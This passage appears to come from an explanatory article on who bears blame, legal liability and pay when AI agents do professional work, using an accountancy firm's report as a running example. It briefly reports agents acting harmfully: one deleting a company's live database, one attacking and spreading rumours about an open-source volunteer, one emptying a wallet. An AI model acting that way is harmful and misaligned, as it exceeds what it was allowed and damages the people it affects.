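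The article that accompanied the results recommends that companies "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also recommends that they "govern the system, not the agent", so that responsibility reaches the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would do. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, since a company can name an employee far more easily than it can divide responsibility among several firms. The named employee may then become the crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

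The vote doesn't settle this, because the experts voted on whether agents should count as decision makers, not on whom to hold accountable instead. Each recommendation has some merit. If nobody is named as responsible, the client who asks about the vans may go back and forth between the firm and the developer, each of which can truthfully say that it didn't control everything. But if only the named person is accountable, the senior accountant has to answer for the developer's training of the agent, the office manager's settings and the partner's deadline.

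A company can mostly resolve the tension by naming someone to answer questions without presuming that person is at fault. The senior accountant can be the person the client calls. Finding out who did wrong still requires looking at everyone who shaped the result, including people at other companies. The danger is that a company will skip this investigation because it already has someone to blame.

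### When naming a person is fair

A company can reduce that danger by deciding in advance what the named person needs. If blame requires control and foresight, as the first premise of the gap argument holds, a company that wants to blame someone for an agent's mistakes has to give that person both. At work, control requires the authority to change the result and the power to refuse it. Foresight requires information about how the agent works and fails, and enough time to use it.

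To deserve blame for an outcome, a person needs authority over the choices that shaped it. The German loan consultants had no authority over the loan. A recruiter who approves a ready-made shortlist has more, but the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) points out that the system has already decided what deserves the recruiter's attention. It is fair to blame the accountancy partner for a poor shortlist only if the partner could also have changed the criteria and searched the rejected applications.

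Besides information, people need some way to check the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that industry guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check what an agent does, but the tools they would need to do this well hardly exist. It also warns that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for checking. An accountant who hasn't prepared a balance sheet by hand for three years may fail to notice the vans even with every document available.

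The time available for checking is easy to measure. If a partner expects six signed reports a week from a senior accountant who has time to check only four, the partner has in effect decided that some of the checks won't happen.

The power to refuse has to be real. An accountant who is allowed to refuse but would lose a bonus for missing the deadline is under pressure that the client can't see. A simple test is whether anyone has ever refused, and what happened to them.

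When one of these conditions is missing, much of the blame passes to whoever withheld that condition, such as a partner who set an impossible deadline or a developer who hid a known fault. People who deprived themselves of a condition, as the owner of the OpenClaw agent did, keep the blame. Someone who lacked time but could have refused to sign deserves blame for signing, though less than someone who had the time and didn't use it.

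These conditions are best settled before the agent starts. Otherwise everyone could have an excuse, since nobody has perfect information or unlimited time. Lee and colleagues suggest that organisations ask beforehand where the AI system will sit in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output, and what that person will need. If the senior accountant agrees in writing that three hours and a list of source documents are enough, the accountant will find it hard to claim otherwise after a mistake. If the accountant says they aren't enough and the partner goes ahead anyway, the partner can't later claim not to have known.

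In the case of the vans, the accountant deserves most of the blame for the missed error if they had three hours, could have asked for proof of ownership and were free to refuse to sign. If the partner insisted on a signature that afternoon, the partner deserves most of it. The office manager, who left out the folder of leases, deserves some blame if anyone had explained what the report needed, and very little otherwise. The developer deserves a share if it knew that the agent guesses when documents are missing and sold it to accountants without a warning.

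## Who must pay for the harm

Suppose the client relied on the accountancy firm's report and offered its vans to a lender as security. The lender then discovered that the vans were leased and charged the client $30,000 in penalties and extra interest. If only those at fault had to pay, and nobody was found to be at fault, the client would bear the loss, even though it didn't choose the agent and had paid the firm to get the figures right. The law therefore sometimes makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault.

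### Paying without being at fault

A shop that sells a broken kettle usually owes the buyer a refund, even if the shopkeeper was careful and nobody blames him, because the buyer paid for a kettle that works. There is a similar case for making the firm pay. It chose the agent, it saves about $400 on each report (before the developer's charge), and it can spread the cost of rare errors over all its clients. If one report in 500 causes a $30,000 loss despite reasonable care, an extra $60 on each $2,000 fee would cover it.

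Legal systems differ on how far to take this reasoning. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing" the fair division of risks from modern technology. English law, by contrast, generally imposes liability for AI only on people who were at fault, with an exception for defective physical products, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). SCL summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge. The statement doesn't bind courts, but few cases about AI have reached them, so it is the best guide to English law for now.

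Whether the client gets its $30,000 depends on how the error happened. The senior accountant may have carelessly signed without asking for proof that the client owns the vans. Or everyone at the firm may have taken reasonable precautions, but the agent misread the leases in a way nobody could have foreseen.

| Route | What the client must prove | Careless version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
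| Contract | The firm broke a promise and this caused the loss | The firm pays, up to any cap | The firm pays only if it guaranteed the figures |
| Negligence | The firm owed the client care, took too little, and caused a foreseeable loss | The firm pays | The client bears the loss |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of their work | The firm pays | The client bears the loss |
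| EU product liability | A defect caused a type of damage that the directive covers | The client bears the loss | The client bears the loss |

### The client's claim against the firm

The client would start with its contract with the firm. Professionals usually promise reasonable skill and care, not a perfect result, so the client would have to show that the firm fell short of that standard. If the firm had guaranteed that every listed asset belonged to the client, the client would only have to show that the guarantee was false and that this caused its loss.

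The contract may also cap what the firm owes. If the cap is ten times the $2,000 fee and the loss is $30,000, the firm pays $20,000 and the client bears the other $10,000. A well-drafted cap also covers negligence claims, so the client can't avoid it by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract. In some legal systems, courts won't enforce unreasonable caps, especially against consumers.

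Negligence doesn't require a contract, but courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. They generally look for a close relationship in which one side took responsibility for the accuracy of what it told the other, such as an accountant writing a report for a paying client. A lender who relied on the same report would have a harder time suing the accountant, unless the accountant knew the lender would rely on it.

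The best-known case about an AI system's false statement followed this route. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but a page linked from the answer said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

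In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

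Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The tribunal awarded damages against Air Canada for a careless statement. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract, though people often describe the case as forcing the airline to honour its chatbot's offer. The tribunal had very little evidence about care, because Air Canada said nothing about how its chatbot worked. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. A company that could show thorough testing would be in a stronger position, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, the case is a good reason not to expect a court to treat an agent as separate from the company that uses it.

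Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's share of the fault.

This law would stop the accountancy firm from using the bad excuse that the agent had decided by itself to count the vans, but it wouldn't make anyone liable who wasn't otherwise. In the careful version, the firm could still say that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, and in either version it could still blame the developer.

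In the careless version, the client should be able to prove negligence. According to SCL, the English statement says a professional could be negligent by, for example, using an unsuitable tool, testing it too little or failing to verify its output. A professional could also be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have, so doing everything by hand isn't a permanent way to avoid the risk.

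The firm might reply that the client should have noticed the error, since it presumably knew that it leased its vans. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts can reduce damages when claimants were careless themselves, including in cases involving AI. If a court found the client a quarter responsible, the firm would owe $22,500.

An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If the accountant was negligent, the firm must pay, and the client doesn't need to show that the partner managed the accountant badly.

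The research institute LawAI points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. On this view, even if the agent is treated as an employee too, as some scholars propose, there is no wrongdoer whose liability the firm could take on. The English statement reaches the same conclusion.

There are two ways around this. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, would hold the firm, as the agent's principal, to the standard of care that the role requires, even if that is the highest standard, whoever or whatever does the work. The other way is a "non-delegable" duty, which a person can't discharge by giving the job to somebody else. Mishcon de Reya reports that someone with such a duty would probably have to pay for harm caused by AI even if they hadn't been negligent in using it. The statement's examples are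 hospitals treating patients and employers providing a safe system of work. An accountant's report isn't among them, so the client shouldn't count on such a duty in the careful version.

### Reaching the developer

The developer often has more money than the firm and knows more about the agent, but the client has no contract with the developer. The firm does, probably on terms the developer wrote. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. If the firm pays a developer $200 a month on such terms, it can recover at most $2,400 of the $30,000. It may recover nothing, since the developer could argue that a payment to the firm's client is an indirect loss.

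A liability cap in the accountancy firm's contract with the developer doesn't reduce what the firm owes its client. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a law firm's advice that such terms don't bind consumers or regulators either. The client can therefore claim the full loss from the accountancy firm, while the developer has agreed to cover very little of it.

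The client could sue the developer in negligence, but would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by a lawyer who sat on the English statement's expert group, says that a company that builds an agent specifically for accountants is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It says the supplier of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others tested too little. A specialist product is therefore somewhat safer for the firm to buy, provided that its developer has enough money to pay damages. In the United States, the *Workday* case over hiring software is testing whether a supplier can instead be held liable as its customer's legal agent.

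Product liability seems the obvious way to make developers pay, because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). It settles an old uncertainty by counting software as a product, including software used over the internet, and it treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

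The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

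None of this helps the client, because the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for three types of damage: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work and any data used for work. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A sole trader in the client's position would also get nothing for the $30,000.

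The same exclusions apply to most harms that AI agents cause in hiring, buying and office work. A rejected applicant's complaint is about discrimination or lost pay. A business that receives twelve desks instead of two has lost money, and PocketOS, whose agent deleted its live database, lost data it used for work. The directive would help someone whose personal agent wiped the family photographs from a home computer, unless they could restore them from a backup for free. The directive does not affect claims under other laws, so the client can still sue the firm for negligence or breach of contract.

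Other countries' product laws don't fill the gap. In Britain, strict product liability probably doesn't cover standalone software, although the Law Commission plans to review this. In the United States, claimants can argue that an agent was defectively designed or lacked warnings, but courts generally don't allow product claims for purely financial loss.

A second European law, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposal,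 citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission formally withdrew it that October.

The accountancy firm's client probably lost little by this, because it would still have had to prove fault, and drafting a business report isn't normally a high-risk use. A rejected job applicant lost more, because hiring systems do count as high-risk and she needs a court to order disclosure if she can't see how an agent ranked her.

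### Proposals for dividing the loss

Under present law, the client recovers its loss if someone at the firm was careless, and otherwise mostly bears the loss itself. Several proposals would change this.

Economists who study law often recommend that the party who could have prevented a loss most cheaply should pay for it, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. Suppose the office manager could have attached the folder of leases to the agent's instructions for $5 of staff time, and the accountant could have asked for proof of ownership for $60. Suppose also that the developer could have made the agent better at reading leases for $2 million, or $20 for each of the 100,000 reports its customers produce. Under this rule, if the agent went wrong because it never had the leases, the firm should pay. If it had the leases and misread them, the developer should pay, because its $20 per report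 is less than the accountant's $60.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, uses this kind of economic reasoning in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* to place liability primarily on developers. But the party that can prevent an error most cheaply changes from one error to the next. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they will use the models but may never hear about the weaknesses. Making any one party responsible for everything would make it liable for risks it couldn't see or control.

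Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible, but also take account of what each of the others contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That is fairer, but somebody has to work out the shares, and on a $30,000 claim the expert witnesses could cost more than the loss. In a practical version, the firm would pay the client in full and then recover the developer's share, so the client wouldn't have to investigate the supply chain. But the firm could recover that share only if the developer's contract, or a law that overrides it, allowed this.

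Strict liability goes further than negligence law because the firm that deploys an agent would pay for any loss the agent caused, even if the firm had been careful. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Clients would not have to prove fault, and the firm would have to consider whether to use the agent at all. If careful use still causes an average loss of $60 per report, a firm that saves only $40 per report by using the agent should stop. Under negligence law it has no financial reason to stop, because its clients bear the $60 loss.

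*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for every harm that AI causes. One good reason to oppose it is that firms might go back to using less reliable people. Suppose a careful junior makes the same $30,000 mistake in one report out of 200, and the agent makes it in one out of 500. The junior's mistakes cost clients an average of $150 per report. But if the firm must pay for the agent's mistakes and not for the careful junior's, it may still prefer the junior. Supporters can answer this by applying strict liability to every report, whoever drafts it. The firm would then have a reason to choose the more accurate of the two, but this would change the law on professional work much more, and clients would pay higher fees.

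Compulsory insurance would make sure money is available, as it does for car accidents, but it doesn't determine who is liable. A liability insurer pays what the firm legally owes, so in the careful version an insured firm would still owe the client nothing. Insurance therefore has to be combined with one of the other rules. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares several approaches to harm from autonomous AI and calls for more work on combining them.

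A harder problem for insurers is that agents using the same model can all start making the same mistake at once, which human accountants rarely do. An insurer that covers 10,000 reports a year, one in 500 of which contains a serious error, expects to pay $600,000 on 20 claims. If a faulty update to a widely used model raises the error rate to one in 20, the insurer owes $15 million on 500 claims. Insurers could respond by limiting how much business they accept from users of any one model, buying insurance of their own, and charging less to firms that test updates before using them. They would also need records of past errors to set their prices, which is a reason to start collecting those records before making the insurance compulsory.

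Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, proposes borrowing from the law on animals, which has long dealt with harm done by things that are neither people nor ordinary tools. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how much control a responsible party has over them. Air Canada's chatbot is a Pomeranian because it has a clear owner and can do little harm. A military system is a pitbull, which is dangerous but has an owner. An agent that spreads rumours about a programmer and has no owner is a fox, and one that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet is a wolf. Each type could have its own rules. For example, a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry something like a dog collar identifying its owner.

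The comparison with animals is less helpful on who should pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* explains that, under the traditional American rule, the owner of a pet is generally liable only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous, while the owner of a wild animal is usually liable regardless. If the firm's agent counts as a pet, the client could lose the case because the agent had never made such a mistake before, which is a worse result for the client than ordinary negligence law might give. Agents are also difficult to sort into these categories because, unlike animals, they can change category suddenly. An agent becomes far more dangerous as soon as someone gives it a payment card.

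Weinstock can partly answer this, since he counts access to money as part of what makes an agent dangerous. Regulators could therefore classify each use of an agent instead of each product. The collar is the most useful part of his proposal. His fox resembles the agent that attacked the Matplotlib volunteer. That agent had an owner who wrote anonymously, so the volunteer needed to know the owner's name more than he needed a new category for the agent.

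Some agents may have no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. They suggest giving such agents limited legal personhood, which could include the duty to answer a lawsuit without the right to vote. They base this on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hiding behind a chain of companies. The court doesn't have to consider the ship conscious to do this. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

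Making an AI agent a legal person wouldn't by itself ensure that anyone is compensated. A ship is worth money, but the accountancy firm's agent owns nothing, so a $30,000 judgment against it would be worthless to the client. Personhood could even leave the client worse off if the firm could argue that the agent was the right party to sue. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, AI agents also "cannot be deterred by liability".

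The reply is to restrict personhood to agents without an identifiable owner, and to require them to hold money or insurance before anyone deals with them. An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) supports the first restriction. It found that five existing legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, each fail where nobody can identify a developer or deployer. But the money or insurance requirement works only if somebody can exclude agents that don't meet it, which also depends on identification. For an agent with a known deployer, personhood adds little. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume, and the accountancy firm's agent does resemble one.

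### What to put in writing first

The accountancy firm can't choose the law, but it can settle much by agreement before the agent starts work. It should begin with records, since A&O Shearman's *AI liability* expects disputes about AI to depend on evidence and causation. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies the facts that matter most to a court: who controlled the agent, what it had authority to do, who relied on it, what was foreseeable, and whether it departed from its task. The firm should therefore keep the agent's log, the list of files it could open, the instructions for each report, the model version and a note of what the accountant checked. The developer's contract should say how long the developer keeps its own logs and entitle the firm to a copy after an incident. If the developer deletes them after 30 days and the lender asks about the vans in month six, nobody may be able to show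 whether the agent misread the leases or never had them.

The firm should also ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss. A twelve-person firm probably can't change a large developer's standard terms. It may do better with a smaller company that sells agents to accountants, and could ask that company to cover up to $50,000 for errors that occur when the firm has followed the instructions. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* similarly advises banks and insurers to consider whether a supplier's use of AI justifies stronger liability terms. If the developer refuses, the firm knows that it is carrying the risk and can set its fee to reflect that.

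The firm should disclose the agent's role and the planned checks in both the engagement letter and the report, and the letter should state the limit on the firm's liability. A client that has confirmed its list of assets in writing will find it harder to blame the firm if the list is wrong.

The contracts should also say who reports a problem, to whom and how quickly. The developer should promise to warn the firm when it finds a fault in the model, such as a tendency to guess when a document is missing, and to give notice before changing the model. Inside the firm, anyone who finds an error should tell the partner the same day, so that the partner can notify the client and the insurer. Many liability policies require prompt notice, and an insurer may refuse a late claim.

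Finally, before the first report goes out, the firm should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that its professional policy covers work drafted by an AI agent, because the policy may predate the agent or exclude AI. The firm should also check the deductible, the part of each claim that it pays itself. With a $10,000 deductible and no cap on its liability in the engagement letter, the insurer would pay $20,000 of the client's $30,000 loss. The firm would pay the other $10,000, which is more than it saves by using the agent on 25 reports.

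## Who gets the money when an agent does the work

If the client's report contains no mistakes, nobody has to pay damages, but the agent has still changed who earns what from it. Take a simplified version in which one worker produces the whole report. Before the firm had an agent, this took ten hours. The firm billed the client $200 an hour and paid the worker $50, so the client paid $2,000, the worker got $500, and the firm kept $1,500 towards its rent, its insurance and the managing partner's income. With the agent, the report takes two hours of the worker's time and $40 of model fees, which go to the developer. (Thorough checking would take longer and shrink the gains.)

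| Arrangement | Client pays | Worker gets | Developer gets | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | $2,000 | $500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Hourly billing, hourly pay | $440 | $100 | $40 | $300 |
| Fixed fee, hourly pay | $2,000 | $100 | $40 | $1,860 |
| Fixed fee, pay per report | $2,000 | $500 | $40 | $1,460 |

The report and the work are the same in the last three rows, but the saving goes to different parties. The client gets all of it under hourly billing, and the firm gets it under a fixed fee with hourly pay. If the firm pays the worker $500 per report, the worker earns the old amount in a fifth of the time. The firm is then $40 worse off, so it has no reason to buy the agent unless it can use the eight hours the worker saves.

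Suppose the firm has enough clients to fill those hours, so the worker produces five reports in ten hours. Under hourly billing, the worker still earns $500 and the firm still keeps $1,500, while clients get five reports for $2,200 instead of one for $2,000. With a fixed fee and hourly pay, the worker still earns $500, but the firm keeps $9,300. If the worker is instead paid per report, the worker earns $2,500 and the firm keeps $7,300. If the firm can't find more clients, a worker on hourly pay loses $400 and may soon lose the job.

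### Competition, bargaining power and contracts

A fixed fee won't stay at $2,000 if rivals have the same agent and want the work. Before the agent, the firm kept $150 for each hour of the worker's time. A rival content with that margin could sell the report for $440, so strong competition would eventually bring the fixed fee down to what the client would pay under hourly billing. That could take years, because clients can't easily tell whether a cheaper accountant is as careful, and switching is a nuisance.

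Competition among developers also affects how much the firm pays for the agent. The agent saves the firm $400 in wages on each report, so under a fixed fee the firm would buy it at any price below $400. It pays $40 only if other developers sell something similar. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, warns that if a few companies own the best models, they could become toll roads across the economy.

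The worker's share depends on how easily the firm could replace them. An accountant whom clients would follow to another firm can ask for part of the $1,860, but someone who only types in the instructions can't. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a comparison by the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson. Over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, and the number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Computers changed both jobs, but Autor argues that the effect depends on whether a technology takes over the expert part of a job or makes the job easier to enter. An agent that reconciles the bank statements may leave an accountant with harder and better-paid work, while one that also makes the difficult judgements may leave work that almost anyone could do.

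Employers also sometimes pay above the going rate to get careful work that no contract can fully describe. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models how AI affects pay and job design in that setting. At the accountancy firm, the partner would have less reason to pay extra if the agent takes over the work that needed care, but more reason if the worker's main task is now to catch the agent's errors. Some of the 24 employees interviewed in 2024 for *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) expected employers to cut their pay to recover the cost of AI. At the firm, that would mean taking the developer's $40 out of the worker's $100.

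The existing contract determines who keeps the saving from using an agent until somebody renegotiates it. If a client signed up in January for a year of reports at $2,000 each, the firm keeps the saving until the following January. Under an hourly contract, the client gets it with the next invoice.

A contract can also give people a reason to hide the saving. A worker on hourly pay who tells the partner that the report now takes two hours loses $400 by saying so. The firm could promise the worker half of any increase in what it keeps, which would be $180 per report under a fixed fee. The worker would still lose $220 per report by being honest, but would earn more overall if the firm had other work to fill the time.

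### Billing for hours that nobody worked

Lawyers have written the most detailed rules on charging for work that AI speeds up. The American Bar Association's ethics committee said in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) that a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts for a court document may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting used to take. Lawyers may generally pass on the cost of using a tool for one particular client, but they must treat ordinary software as overhead unless the client has agreed otherwise. They normally may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that they will also use for other clients.

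Under these rules, the accountancy firm's $440 bill is right only if the $40 is a charge for this one report. If the $40 is a share of a monthly subscription, the client should pay $400 and the firm keeps $260.

The association's opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own rules. The Texas bar's ethics committee reached the same conclusion about hourly work in February 2025. According to Ezel's summary, lawyers may not charge for hours that AI saved, but may pass on a tool's per-use fees at the price they paid.

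Flat fees are more contentious. The American Bar Association's committee thought it might be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee when an AI tool makes the work much faster. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, finds the limits on hourly billing understandable but the limits on flat fees potentially troubling. The objection has some force, because a lawyer who must cut a flat fee whenever the hours fall is in effect billing by the hour and has little reason to become faster.

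Virginia took the opposite view. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) keeps the rule that hourly fees follow actual time, but holds that charging an unchanged non-hourly fee for AI-assisted work isn't unreasonable in itself. Virginia's rule lists eight factors for judging a fee, and time and labour are only part of one. The others include the result, the lawyer's experience and the usual local price. The work may even require more skill, since someone has to know when to use the tool and how to spot its errors. The lawyer must still explain the basis of the fee, and may need to explain more when the work takes far less time than before.

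Virginia's position is better when the client knows how the firm works and can get another quote. It is much weaker when the client agreed to $2,000 because it expected ten hours of an accountant's attention. So the accountancy firm should tell the client, before they agree on the fee, that an agent will do most of the drafting. The lawyers' rules don't bind accountants, but a bill for ten hours when the worker spent two would be false in any profession.

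The rule on hourly billing also protects clients less than it seems to, because it limits the hours but does little to limit the rate. If the accountancy firm raised its rate from $200 to $800, it would charge $1,640 for two hours and the model fees, and would still keep $1,500. The client would save only $360. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, average revenue at the 200 largest American law firms grew by about 13% in a year, mostly because of a double-digit rise in hourly rates. Their expenses also rose by 10.2%. The report shows that large firms can raise their rates, though not that AI caused the increase.

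### Pricing by result

Many advisers now recommend charging for the finished work. Bays, in *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance*, encourages Oklahoma's lawyers to consider flat and value-based fees, although Virginia's opinion doesn't apply to them. A fixed price benefits the client because the firm bears the cost of the agent's failures. If the agent's draft is so bad that the worker spends twelve hours redoing it from scratch, an hourly client pays $2,400 plus the model fees, while a fixed-fee client still pays $2,000.

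Some sellers of AI agents charge only when the agent succeeds. The software company Intercom has charged $0.99 for each customer query that its agent resolves. It counts a query as resolved even if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers have presumably given up. Buyers should check a sample of "resolved" queries themselves, since the seller earns money from each one.

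An accountant has to be more careful with this kind of pricing. Charging for a finished report is fine, but a fee due only if a lender approves the client's loan would reward the accountant for counting the leased vans as assets. The American accountants' professional code bans such fees for clients whose accounts the same firm audits or reviews. Even where the code allows them, they would give the lender less reason to trust the accountant's signature.

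### What people pay someone who used AI

People seem to pay workers less simply for having used AI. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 studies in which 3,846 participants decided how much to pay workers who had or hadn't used AI tools. The participants consistently paid the AI users less. Most of the studies used imagined workers, but the last two involved real bonuses, so the effect wasn't limited to hypothetical pay.

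Part of the explanation is that participants thought someone who had used AI deserved less credit. Kim and colleagues found that a contract term meant to protect the worker weakened the part of the effect that came from credit but didn't remove it.

The revised version, *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 studies and 4,956 people. The pay penalty for using AI appeared across different tasks, kinds of worker and forms of payment, regardless of what people thought of the output's quality. It depended on perceived effort and perceived agency, meaning how far people saw the worker as the source of the main creative or intellectual contribution. Workers who kept control of the central creative tasks recovered most of the lost pay. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty.

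The penalty could be smaller at a real firm, because the participants were judging strangers, whereas the accountancy partner has known the worker for years and may need to keep them. It could also be larger, since the partner saves real money by deciding that the agent did the work. In the example, the partner might feel that $500 is too much for two hours, even if the worker used them to find an error that would have cost the client $30,000.

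Workers who have been judged for relying on AI still judge others for it. In an online experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers used AI less when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on it. Returning workers then scored 20 real profiles, each showing another worker's accuracy in an earlier job and how much they had used AI. They gave heavier AI users lower scores, even though they earned more if their scores matched how many answers those people later got right. The lower scores may reflect a judgement about skill rather than prejudice, because a worker who was 80% accurate with little help may be more skilled than one who needed a lot. But they give workers a reason to avoid a useful tool or hide that they use it.

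The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes the case of Aubrey, an employee who spent more than a year on a project to speed up a manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present it as Claude's work, then told senior leaders that Aubrey had built it in a minute with AI. Her annual review was lukewarm, and her manager admitted that the presentation had counted against her. Christoph Riedl, a researcher on the pay experiments, says that managers who hear only that someone used AI tend to assume the AI led the work. He recommends explaining exactly what the person did.

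A line such as "drafted with AI" could therefore cost the worker money. A detailed disclosure of what people checked, which the client needs anyway, would also show the partner what the worker contributed. Mandatory labelling can backfire if it's too crude. The Next Web also quotes an engineering executive at Adidas who says mandatory attribution made his engineers stop using AI because they didn't want a footnote crediting Claude on their best work.

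### Pay set by an AI manager

People may accept low pay more readily from an AI manager than from a human one. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 382 people in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which requires gathering materials and crafting simpler tools first. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents to match.

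One group of workers had a human manager who was an expert player. A second had an AI system that rated them by rules about how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe. A third had a human manager who saw the AI system's recommendations. A fourth had a different AI system, trained on people's ratings of recorded games.

| Manager | Rated "advanced" | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents |
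| Human with AI recommendations | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on ratings of recordings | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based system cut pay by about 40%, largely because it gave almost nobody the top rating. Workers had rated their own ability before they began. If managers had accepted those ratings, the average wage would have been about 28 cents, very close to what the human managers paid. The workers who got less than their own rating implied were mainly the 31% who had rated themselves advanced. Most of the others got at least as much as their rating implied. People may overrate themselves, and there was no objective measure of what each worker should have earned.

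Workers under the rule-based system didn't rate their treatment as less fair than workers under human managers did, and Dong and colleagues detected no loss of motivation. People's sense of fairness depended strongly on whether the rating matched their own view of their ability when the manager was human, but much less under the rule-based system. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to feel disrespected by an impersonal system, and call the result a route to "silent exploitation".

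The study's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The range of plausible effects for the rule-based system included a fall in motivation as large as the one Dong and colleagues did detect under the other AI system, which cut pay by 60%. Workers couldn't talk to each other, so they had no easy way to find out that someone else was earning 29 cents. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and most participants were young men who already played Minecraft. Someone who depends on the wage and has colleagues to compare it with would probably notice sooner and mind more.

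If the accountancy firm lets an agent rate its staff, it should compare the agent's ratings with those a manager would have given, rather than assume they are fair because nobody complains. It should also publish how many people get each rating and what each rating pays. Andon Labs avoided part of this problem by guaranteeing the pay of the staff its agent Luna managed.

### The people whose work trained the model

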